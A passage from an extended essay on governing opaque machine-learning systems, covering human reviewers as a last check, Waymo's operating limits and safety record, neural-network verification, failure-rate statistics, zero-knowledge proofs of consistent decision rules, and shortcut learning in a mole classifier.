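Human oversight is weakest for the models whose mistakes are hardest to see. A case worker who investigates a suspected fraud and finds nothing cannot be sure whether the model was wrong or the fraud was well hidden. The bankruptcy model is even harder to check, because its users are outside consultants who advise struggling companies, and the agency takes no responsibility for how they use it.

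Even for signatures, people may check only the documents that the model marks as unsigned. A case worker told the researchers that the system marks some documents "document signed, everything is okay" and marks the others differently, and that "these cases we go through". If "these cases" means only the documents marked as unsigned, then an unsigned document that the model passed would never reach a person. The remark is ambiguous, and Asatiani and colleagues say that a person verifies every suggestion. But passing a document is also a decision, just as giving no alert was for the Copenhagen emergency-call program.

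### How good is a person as the last check?

Suppose that a share $e$ of a model's outputs are wrong. A reviewer catches a share $c$ of those errors, but also overturns a share $o$ of the correct outputs by mistake. After the review, the share of decisions that are wrong is

$$r = e(1-c) + (1-e)\,o.$$

If the model is wrong 5% of the time, and the reviewer catches 80% of its errors and overturns 1% of its correct outputs, about 2% of the final decisions are wrong. If the reviewer catches only 40% of the errors, about 4% are wrong.

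Asatiani and colleagues report none of these three numbers for the agency. Their evidence that its limits worked comes mostly from the people who built and used the models. The agency half funded the post of the doctoral student who kept the diaries, and the team interviewed none of the companies that filed the documents. They acknowledge that they studied a single public body and could not examine long-term effects. They also warn that a model people can read is better than an enveloped opaque one, and that organisations should make a serious effort to find a readable model first. The study shows that an agency can use opaque models as assistants and withdraw them when they fail, but it provides little evidence about opaque models that decide alone, because people did so much of the deciding here.

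A later study led by one of the same authors gives a closer view of the human reviewers. *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability* (Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 11 people at three other organisations: a tax office, a hospital and a multinational company. The company vets the safety policies of about 80,000 new contractors a year, and its data scientists built a model to help. In a blind test, an early version exposed mistakes by the expert who had written the criteria. The expert resisted at first, then conceded when a data scientist pointed to the relevant passage. The finished program highlights the words that led to each assessment, so a reviewer can go straight to the text.

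Developers at the hospital were building a model to warn nurses about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was meant to supplement nurses' rounds of the waiting area, but during development the developers learned that nurses were too busy with paperwork and other patients to make these rounds. A list of the system's safeguards based on the official procedure would have wrongly included the rounds.

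Rinta-Kahila and colleagues review earlier research showing that experts dismiss useful advice from opaque systems that give no explanation, yet organisations also rely too heavily on systems that are producing errors. Explanations do not reliably prevent this over-reliance, because people overlook them if reading them doesn't seem worth the trouble. The same review describes a more successful practice, in which some radiologists examined the scan again when a model disagreed with them, and their final decisions became more accurate.

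The radiologists could look at a scan, and the Danish case workers could look at a page. Reviewers probably do best when they have their own evidence and enough time to examine it, although a handful of case studies can't establish that. An organisation that depends on a human check could measure how well it works by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Without such a measurement, knowing that a person checks every decision doesn't show how much protection the check gives.

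### A boundary drawn on a map

A car in traffic cannot wait for a person to review its decisions. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, employs remote staff whom a car can contact for information in unusual situations, but this helps only if the car's software first detects that the situation is unusual.

In 2019 Robbins thought driverless cars were too difficult to envelop and therefore unethical to use. He wrote that a full envelope would require every car on the road to be driverless, since human drivers are unpredictable, and pedestrians and cyclists to stay off the road. Signs and lane markings would transmit signals, so that mud or fog could not hide them, and the cars would be unable to leave the enveloped zone. He also complained that carmakers did not say where and when people should use their automated modes, and he thought nobody really knew whether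 the cars were meant only for new roads on clear days.

The industry's answer to that complaint is the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a company has designed its vehicle to drive itself. These can include roads, speeds, weather and time of day. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must approve the domain. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) records that the DMV approved a larger one on November 21, 2025. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reports that until then the company could operate in Northern California only on the San Francisco Peninsula and in San Jose, and in Southern California mainly within Los Angeles. The new area included the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California.

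An operational design domain limits where a driverless taxi goes, but the taxi can still meet children, cyclists and drunk drivers there, and it can kill them. So driverless taxis, like the mole classifier, can be acceptable only if their serious errors are rare enough.

### The safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes on ordinary streets with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

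| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row amounts to about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Seven crashes injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The advantage was smallest in rear-end collisions, where injury crashes fell by 48%.

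This is the company's own analysis, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require, and anyone can download the data. Police never hear about many minor crashes involving human drivers, so Waymo assumes that 32% go unreported and raises the human injury rate to match. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, and the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found 90% fewer bodily injury claims for its cars than for recent models driven by people. None of the problems with Waymo's analysis seems large enough to account for the whole difference.

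The record has two more serious gaps. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone. It also leaves freeways out of the comparison, because it has driven too little on them.

A growing fleet can have more crashes even as each car becomes safer. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the newspaper's own analysis of federal data found that the rate per mile was falling. Waymo's record does not cover other companies. Federal regulators opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, and a California State Assembly paper notes that Cruise lost both of its permits to run driverless cars.

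### Where the boundary failed

The longest-running problem involved school buses. American drivers must stop while a bus flashes its red lights to let children on or off. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) describes a letter from the Austin school district listing 19 violations since the start of the school year, including one while a student was still crossing the road. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, which quotes the company's explanation, says Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A car would yield to the bus, then calculate that it might be in the way and drive on.

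The school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. This limit would have been an envelope in Robbins's sense, and nobody would have needed to understand the software to apply it. Waymo instead updated the software, which did require understanding how the car decided. Its safety chief said that the update, completed by November 17, 2025, had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that a year later the federal road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

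Flooding exposed another gap on April 20, 2026, when an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit slowed down for floodwater but did not stop. The company narrowed its cars' operating limits that day by tightening weather restrictions and changing its maps, then recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).

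The freeway failures were more persistent. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026, after its cars had entered lanes closed for construction. *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) counts at least 13 such incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, the software had prioritised avoiding another hazard in some of the Bay Area cases and had not recognised the work zone in others. Waymo made changes and resumed the service.

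On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active freeway closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in other states. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company filed two more recalls on November 19. Waymo said none of the incidents in closed lanes had caused a collision or an injury.

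These failures have something in common with the toy animal. A car needs only its own position to stay inside an area on a map. But if a work crew closes a lane in that area overnight, the car has to recognise cones, signs and flashing lights to stay out of the lane. The boundary then depends on the opaque software it is supposed to contain. For limits of this type, Robbins's separation between knowing a machine's boundaries and knowing how it works no longer holds.

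His proposal for roads that transmit signals would at least partly restore the separation, because a car would not have to rely on its cameras to locate a work zone that transmitted its own position. California has taken a step in that direction with the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, which let emergency officials declare a temporary zone that driverless vehicles must leave and may not enter.

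### Can a record replace the missing boundary?

Robbins anticipates the appeal to statistics and writes that "no utilitarian calculus" can change the disturbing idea that a car may hit a pedestrian or a barrier for reasons nobody knows. He accepts that drunk drivers are beyond anyone's control, but thinks people should be able to control the tools they use. This distinction may matter to a passenger choosing a taxi, but it is hard to see why it should matter to a pedestrian, who controls neither the software nor the drunk driver and is better off facing whichever is less likely to hit them.

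His position is also hard to reconcile with his view of the mole classifier, whose opacity he doesn't regard as a problem if it is more effective than dermatologists. If a measured success rate can justify that machine, it should count in favour of a car too. For ordinary streets in the cities where Waymo operates, the evidence is now good enough to reject his blanket conclusion. Keeping the cars off those streets until someone had built a full envelope would probably have led to dozens more serious crashes, if people had driven the same miles.

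A safety record is a poorer substitute for a boundary in conditions the record doesn't cover. Waymo's figures exclude freeways, and they combine many versions of the software, so they can't show that the next update will be as safe. An average can also hide a danger to a particular group. A fleet that injures far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do may still be unusually dangerous for road workers or children getting off a bus. And because the cars that entered closed lanes hit nobody, those incidents would not appear in a table of injuries. A regulator who relies on a record instead of a full boundary therefore has to count how often cars cross a limit as well as how often they hurt someone.

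Obtaining the record is also a problem, because Waymo's required hundreds of millions of miles on public roads, and the people on those roads did not volunteer for an experiment. Expanding the permitted area in stages, with trained staff in the cars first, reduces this objection but does not remove it. This approach works only if the authorities are willing to shrink the area again, as California did in November.

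The DMV will reconsider its freeway ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles. The November incidents came after the company had taken corrective action over similar ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The department therefore has good reason to ask for more than another software update and a few weeks without incidents.

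## Can what a machine does be guaranteed without knowing how it does it?

A driving record covers only the situations the cars have already met. For some machines, engineers can rule out certain outputs in advance, even in situations nobody has tried, without understanding how the model works. They can limit what the machine can do, or prove mathematically that it will not produce those outputs. If neither works, they can use tests to estimate how often it will fail. Cryptography offers a different assurance, that an organisation applied one fixed rule to everyone.

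### Limiting the outputs

Suppose that a model controls a pump that delivers a painkiller, and that the pump's valve cannot pass more than 2 millilitres an hour. If the model asks for a dose of $f(x)$, the patient receives

$$y = \min(f(x),\,2).$$

An inspector can confirm this limit by examining the valve. Whether the model is a neural network or a random number generator, the patient will never receive more than 2 millilitres an hour. AlphaGo's restriction to legal moves gives the same kind of assurance.

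In safety-critical fields such as aviation, design starts from what *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) calls invariants, which are properties that must always hold. For example, engineers may require that an aircraft's control surfaces always respond when the pilot moves a control. They might then fit several motors to each surface so that it can still move if one motor fails.

A fixed limit is not enough when no output is safe in every situation. With some drugs, too little is as dangerous as too much, and an instruction to turn left can save an aircraft in one encounter and destroy it in another. Engineers can then add a checker, a simple program that examines the input and the model's output together. If the output passes the check $C$, the machine acts on it. If not, the machine takes a fallback action $s(x)$:

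$$\text{action} = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } C(x, f(x)) \text{ holds} \\ s(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

People can read the checker even if they can't read the model. Checking works best when an answer is hard to find but easy to verify. A model might draw up a hospital's rota by a method nobody can follow, and a few lines of code could confirm that no nurse has two shifts at once. But nobody can write a simple checker for the mole classifier, because checking whether "benign" is right would require solving the original problem.

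The checker also needs accurate information and a safe fallback. A rule against entering closed lanes does not work if the car does not recognise the closure, as happened in some of Waymo's freeway incidents. Stopping is a safe fallback for a welding arm but often not for a car on a freeway. An agent that can type any command into a computer has no short list of outputs to restrict.

### Proving a limit on the model itself

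Engineers can also try to prove that the model stays within a limit without a valve or a checker. They state a property of the form

$$\text{for every } x \in X,\quad f(x) \in Y,$$

where $X$ is a set of inputs and $Y$ is now the set of acceptable outputs, rather than of all possible ones. A program called a verifier then looks for either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in $X$ whose output lies outside $Y$. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out, a test checks one input, whereas a proof covers the whole set.

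A tiny network is enough to show the method. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which can each take any value from 0 to 1, and it calculates

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = 0.5\,h_1 + 0.5\,h_2.$$

The operation $\max(0,\cdot)$ leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. It is common in real networks, where engineers call a unit that uses it a ReLU. Suppose $y$ must never exceed 0.6.

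The simplest verifiers use interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. The smallest possible value of $x_1 - x_2$ is 0 − 1 = −1 and the largest is 1 − 0 = 1, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1. The same reasoning puts $h_2$ between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 0.6. $h_1$ can reach 1 only when $x_2$ is 0, and $h_2$ only when $x_2$ is 1, so they cannot both reach 1. The calculation misses this because it treats the two units as independent, although they share their inputs. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) discusses this error as the dependency problem.

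One remedy is to cut the range of $x_2$ into slices and repeat the calculation for each. If $x_2$ lies between 0 and 0.25, then $h_1$ is at most 1 and $h_2$ at most 0.25, so $y$ is at most 0.625. In the next slice, $h_1$ is at most 0.75 and $h_2$ at most 0.5, which gives 0.625 again, as do the other two slices. With eight slices the bound falls to 0.5625. In general, $k$ equal slices give

$$y \le 0.5 + \frac{0.5}{k}.$$

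Eight slices are therefore enough to prove the limit of 0.6 for all of the infinitely many inputs. Nobody had to decide what $h_1$ and $h_2$ represent, and they may not represent anything. The verifier uses the weights, so whoever runs it needs access to them, but nobody has to understand them. For properties like this one, Robbins is right that people can know what a machine will do without knowing how it decides.

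The true maximum is 0.5, which slicing approaches but never reaches. A verifier can prove it exactly by checking every combination of units being on (positive) or off (zero). If both are on, the terms in $x_2$ cancel and $y = x_1 - 0.5$, which is at most 0.5. If only one is on, $y$ is half of a number no greater than 1. If both are off, $y$ is 0. Two units give four cases, but $n$ units can give $2^n$, which is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 units.

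### From aircraft to photographs

The first serious test of these methods was on a network with 300 such units, built for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. The original system looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and its developers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes in the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice, namely "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

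Earlier certification had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue in *Reluplex* that such tests cannot establish that a network is free of faults, because it might go wrong at some point between the tested ones. They also show that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. Their verifier, also called Reluplex, splits a unit into its on and off cases only when it has to, and it never came close to splitting all 300 units.

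Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks would never advise "clear of conflict" in specified encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. It proved another property, concerning a distant, slower aircraft, for 41 networks in about four and a half days of computing, but ran out of time on the other four. It also found an input for which one network's advice differed from the table's, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

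The researchers had required that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft was far away and slow. Of the 36 networks tested, 35 violated this property. The researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the problem was with the property rather than the networks. Verification can't establish whether a property is the right one to check.

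Progress on these networks was quick. Wang and colleagues took no more than four hours to prove a property that Reluplex had failed to settle in five days, partly by tracking formulas such as $x_1 - x_2$ instead of just their ranges. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered that year's contest between verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven entered the next one. Three verifiers settled all 186 questions about ACAS Xu, with less than two minutes allowed for each. The table gives the best result by a single verifier on five of the 2026 tasks. The parameters are the weights and other numbers that training adjusts.

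| Network | Parameters | Inputs covered by each question | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state within fixed limits | 6 proved, 6 refuted |
| ACAS Xu | About 13,000 | Ranges of distance, angle and speed | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small changes to one photograph | 0 proved, 36 refuted, 9 open |
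| TinyImageNet (photographs of objects) | 3.6 million | Small changes to one photograph | 139 proved, 39 refuted, 22 open |
| VGGNet-16 (photographs of objects) | 138 million | Small changes to one photograph | 18 proved |

The largest network has about 10,000 times as many parameters as ACAS Xu, but the proofs about it are much narrower. Each one shows that the label for a single photograph stays the same if the pixels change slightly. Another task is to determine whether a label stays the same when the camera moves about a hundredth of a millimetre. Most proofs that cover every situation a machine can encounter are for networks with only a few inputs.

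The traffic-sign networks correctly classified between 82% and 96% of the German test images. Yet the best verifier found small changes that altered the label in 36 of 45 cases, and no verifier proved any case safe. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this may make them less accurate. One image classifier, trained to withstand very small changes, correctly classified 83.5% of its test images and was provably stable on 66.0%. When researchers trained the same design to withstand changes four times as large, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

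Computer memory is another obstacle. Standard verifiers must fit whole tables of weights and other tables of the same kind on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin cut peak memory use by 34% to 39% on some networks by dividing the weights between two processors, without changing the bounds. They found that the main bottleneck in the most thorough searches was a different set of numbers, which the verifier stores for each unit.

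Guarantees are harder to obtain for language models. *BlockCert* (2025) tested error bounds on a model with 1.1 billion parameters but claims no formal guarantee for all possible inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proves several properties of a modified version of GPT-2, an early language model, for a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. The researchers replaced one of the model's mechanisms with a short program that people can read, and the proofs don't apply to the original GPT-2. In this case, the guarantee depended on knowing how part of the model works and rewriting that part.

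A small, verified network might instead screen what reaches a large model. The 2026 competition included two networks with about 4,000 parameters each that classify sentences, for example to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. The best verifiers settled all 1,080 claims about these networks, proving 418 and refuting 662. But a separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proofs cover only what happens after that step. They apply to a box of numbers drawn around some paraphrases of a sentence, and another paraphrase may fall outside it.

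Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once. The runner-up, which an AI model, Claude, largely built over two months, made no such errors. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds numbers, so a result very close to the limit may not hold for the software in use.

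### Counting failures in tests

Testing does not require the weights or a mathematical definition of the inputs, and it works on models of any size. It can also measure things nobody can write as a formula, such as whether a diagnosis was right, provided someone finds out the true answer.

Suppose that a machine fails on an unknown share $p$ of cases and then passes $n$ tests in a row. If the tests are independent, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

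$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound is about 0.1%, which allows 1,000 failures in a million uses. Engineers would need 3 million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million. Even if all 1.5 million simulated encounters for the collision-avoidance system were independent and had no failures, the bound would be two in a million.

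Tests can miss rare failures, as the tiny network shows. Suppose someone claims that its output never exceeds 0.499. The claim fails for only about 0.1% of possible inputs, nearly all with $x_1$ above 0.999. An engineer who tried 3,000 random inputs would have about a 5% chance of finding no counterexample. A verifier that worked through the four cases would find one immediately.

The rule also depends on who is in the test. Three thousand photographs of 300 patients are not 3,000 independent tests, because moles on the same person often look alike. If only 30 of 3,000 independent cases involve dark skin, a perfect score bounds the error rate at 0.1% overall but at about 10% for patients with dark skin. If the machine fails and the developers retrain it, they need new cases to test it on, because they may have only fitted it to the old ones.

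### Showing that everyone faced the same rule

A loan applicant may worry that the bank uses a more generous rule for its friends. The bank could publish its rule, but it may want to keep it secret, and a list of neural-network weights would not help the applicant much. Kroll and six co-authors proposed a way round this problem in a law-review article, *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). A blog post on the work, *accountable algorithms* (2016), calls the aim "procedural regularity", which means that an organisation fixes its rule in advance and applies it the same way in every case.

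The bank begins with a cryptographic commitment, which Coin Center's *How can Cryptographic Proofs Provide a Guarantee of Financial Solvency?* compares to a sealed envelope. The bank puts its rule $f$ and a secret random number $r$ through a public mathematical procedure $H$, and publishes the short result, $c = H(f, r)$. Nobody can feasibly work out the rule from $c$. The bank also cannot feasibly find a different rule that gives the same $c$, so it can't switch rules later without detection.

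When the bank decides on an application $x$ with the result $y$, it also gives the applicant a zero-knowledge proof. This is a proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. Here the statement is

$$\text{there are } f \text{ and } r \text{ such that } c = H(f,r) \text{ and } f(x) = y.$$

A simple game shows how something like this can be proved without revealing $f$. Anna wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. The friend hides them behind his back, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers the friend is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

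If the bank's rule uses random numbers, as a lottery does, the bank must also fix in advance how it will get them. Otherwise it could run the lottery repeatedly until the person it favoured won. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes how commitments and proofs together produce a log of decisions that any member of the public can check. An article from the London School of Economics argues that a computer's decisions can be much easier to review than those of a team of bureaucrats. This is true at least of procedural regularity, because a team of loan officers cannot prove in a comparable way that it treated everyone alike.

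Zero-knowledge proofs work on opaque models because they confirm a calculation without interpreting it. Their main drawback is the computing time they need. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), a system called zkGPT can prove in under 25 seconds that an output came from GPT-2, with a proof of about 101 kilobytes. It uses a version of the model with rounded numbers and does not yet cover training or long texts. A related method, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, proves facts about how a model was trained, but its developers still had to extend it beyond logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model.

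The sealed rule can still be unfair. It might reject everyone from one neighbourhood or approve everyone on a list of the manager's friends, and every proof would still be valid because the bank would be applying the rule consistently. To exclude this, the bank would have to prove something more about the rule or open the envelope for a court. The proofs also do not show that the facts in an application are true. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* applies similar methods to governments, so that the public can confirm that secret records comply with secret rules. This would expose an official who broke the rules, but citizens still could not object to rules they had never seen.

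### Why a guarantee can miss the harm

A proof needs a mathematical definition of the inputs it covers. Engineers can easily define a range of aircraft speeds, but "all photographs of moles" has no such definition. Most possible arrangements of pixels look like static, and nobody has a formula that picks out the ones that show a mole. Verifiers therefore usually start from one photograph and prove only that small changes to it don't change the label. If the network wrongly labelled a melanoma "benign" in the original photograph, the proof would show that it gives the altered versions the same wrong label.

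Some researchers use a second network in place of the missing definition. In one task from the 2026 competition, a network generates pictures of a vehicle on the road from five numbers, including the vehicle's distance. Another network estimates the distance from the picture. The two best verifiers settled 20 of 21 questions about whether the estimate would be close enough for every picture generated from a given range of numbers. The results don't cover pictures that a real camera can take but the generator can't produce.

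Test results have a similar weakness, because they apply only to the mix of cases in the test. Suppose that a classifier fails on 0.1% of common moles and 20% of a rare type. If the rare type makes up 1% of the test, the overall failure rate is

$$0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.2 \approx 0.3\%.$$

At a specialist clinic where 30% of moles are of the rare type, the same classifier would fail on about 6% of moles. Researchers call such a difference between the cases in testing and in use a distribution shift. It invalidates the earlier statistics even though the model has not changed. The shift does not affect a valve that limits a dose. A proof also remains valid for the inputs it covers, but more of the machine's inputs may now fall outside that set.

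Black-box tests can also miss a harmful behaviour that appears only on very rare inputs, whether it arose by accident or somebody put it there.

Other harms depend on what happens after the machine produces its output. The proofs about ACAS Xu concern its advice, and Katz and colleagues leave it to future work to verify that aircraft following that advice avoid each other. Kroll gives an example from lending, in which a credit-scoring system underrates a minority group and the company corrects this by raising the group's scores. If the system is poor at recognising which members of the group can repay, the extra loans may go to people who cannot, and their defaults may leave the group worse off. An engineer could prove that every score had risen by the promised amount without discovering this harm.

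### Is any system really inscrutable?

Kroll nevertheless rejects the idea that some computer systems are beyond understanding. He thinks people who call a system a black box focus on its machinery when they should ask who chose to use it, for what purpose, and why they thought it would work. An organisation that puts a system into use has judged it fit for some purpose, and others can demand to see the reasons for that judgement. If the organisation has none because it simply ran a learning procedure on whatever data it had, Kroll considers this malpractice, not a sign that the system can't be understood.

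He distinguishes two ways to understand a system. *Intensional* understanding comes from its design, including the developers' goals, the alternatives they rejected and the evidence that the result meets the requirements. *Extensional* understanding comes from measuring its inputs, outputs and effects. For example, journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that courts use to judge how likely an arrested person is to be arrested again. They compared its ratings with what later happened, which did not require explaining any single rating, and found that it wrongly rated black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people.

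Kroll agrees with Robbins that people often don't need to know the exact mechanism, and he doubts that explaining each decision is the way to govern such systems. But in addition to Robbins's five facts, he wants records of how the developers made their choices, and he wants the operator to keep measuring the system's effects, because old assumptions stop being true as the world changes. Seattle's fire department had no such measurements for its nurse-line prompts.

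Kroll's argument is a convincing reply to organisations that use complexity as an excuse, but it is less convincing when he claims that people can *always* examine and explain a system's mechanisms. He acknowledges that learned models are generally hard to understand at that level and that no audit is guaranteed to reveal the whole mechanism. A doctor might learn from a design document why the developers chose a neural network and which cameras they tested, but not how the network will classify an unfamiliar mole. Kroll mentions aviation as a field where complex systems come with firm safety guarantees. The ACAS Xu networks support his point, but they are small and have five inputs with clear physical meanings, unlike a model that takes photographs or text.

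One of his own examples shows where an evaluator may still need to know the mechanism. He imagines a lending model that has learned to favour well-dressed applicants, because good clothes tend to go with a high income. Since wearing a suit doesn't make anyone more likely to repay, he says a proper evaluation should reject the model. An evaluator can spot the problem in the list of inputs if the application form asks about quality of clothing. But if the input is a video interview, the evaluator first has to discover that the model is responding to clothes, which a high success rate on past applicants would not reveal.

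## Do known inputs and outputs reveal what a machine has learned?

The most serious objection to confining opacity to a machine's internal process is that people who don't know how the machine decides may not know what it is responding to either, even if they can describe its inputs and outputs correctly. A lender may not realise that its model responds to applicants' clothes. Similarly, someone who knows Robbins's five facts about the mole classifier may not know what in a photograph it responds to. Besides the mole, the photograph shows skin, hair, shadows and sometimes a doctor's pen marks, and any of these could affect the score.

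Suppose each photograph consists of the mole, $m$, and the background, $b$, and the classifier's score is $f(m,b)$. The developers want the score to depend only on $m$, but training adjusts the weights in whatever way reduces the error on the training photographs. If malignant moles tend to have different backgrounds from benign ones, a model that uses $b$ will make fewer errors. Researchers then call $b$ a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what the model is supposed to judge. The photographs that developers hold back for testing usually come from the same collection, so the shortcut works on them too and the test result looks excellent.

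### How a network works and what it has learned

The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes two dimensions of opacity in neural networks. Søgaard (2024) explains in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* that the first concerns how a network changes its mapping in response to data, and the second concerns what it has learned.

Robbins uses the same words differently. His "how" includes both what a network has learned and the steps of its calculation. People probably don't need to know the steps, but it is less clear that they can do without knowing the considerations that affect the result.

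People can study what a network has learned without following its calculations. In 2018, physicists trained a network to pick out signs of a hypothetical new particle in simulated collisions. They then adjusted the data so that one physical quantity no longer carried any information, and measured how much worse the network did. In one version of the experiment, the network still had some success without information about the particle's mass, but it did no better than chance when the physicists also removed a quantity related to the directions in which the particles flew apart. The physicists could tell that the network relied on these two quantities without interpreting its weights. But they knew which quantities to try because the collisions came from a simulation based on physics they understood.

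In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan makes a different distinction. The external problem is whether enough evidence connects a model to what it is supposed to be about. The internal problem is whether an account of what the model responds to is faithful to the model. Sullivan focuses on when a model helps scientists understand something, but the distinction is also useful for deciding when a hospital should use one.

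Sullivan compares the mole classifier with a network that Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained to tell from photographs of faces whether people were gay or heterosexual. The two networks use roughly the same method and are about equally opaque. Doctors already have good evidence that melanomas look different from harmless moles, but the supposed connection between facial structure and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial. The second network therefore has a much worse external problem. It also has an internal problem. Researchers used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that contribute most to the output, and found that the network relied heavily on makeup and hairstyle, so its accuracy was weak evidence for any theory about the shape of faces.

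Sullivan thinks that the external problem is usually the important one, and that better evidence about the world can make up for ignorance of a model's inner details. Boge replies that such evidence may not be enough, because a network may have learned features for which scientists have no concepts, and then they would not know which connection to investigate. This is a problem for Robbins, who defends opaque machines partly because they do not rely on reasons that people can put into words. Such a feature might be an undiscovered sign of cancer or a trace of the clinic's camera, and the machine's success rate at that clinic would not show which.

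### Ink on the skin

Doctors sometimes draw on the skin beside a suspicious mole with a violet surgical marker. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested whether the ink affected a neural network approved for medical use in Europe. Its developers had trained the network on more than 120,000 labelled photographs. The researchers photographed 130 moles with and without ink, then cropped the marked photographs so that only the mole remained. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they reported.

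| Photographs of the same moles | Harmless moles classified as melanoma (of 107) | Melanomas detected (of 23) |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 17 | 22 |
| With ink | 58 | 23 |
| With the ink cropped out | 3 | 23 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms, although the moles were the same. In the notation above, the researchers held $m$ fixed and changed $b$. Heat maps they made from the network's internal calculations also pointed to the ink, but the photographs were enough to establish the effect.

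The missing fact was probably about the training data. The researchers suspected that ink had appeared mostly in photographs of melanomas, so the network learned to associate ink with melanoma. No one would have foreseen this from the description "more than 120,000 photographs of skin growths, with diagnoses", although it is true. The researchers advised doctors to keep ink out of photographs meant for the network, which is a simple form of envelopment.

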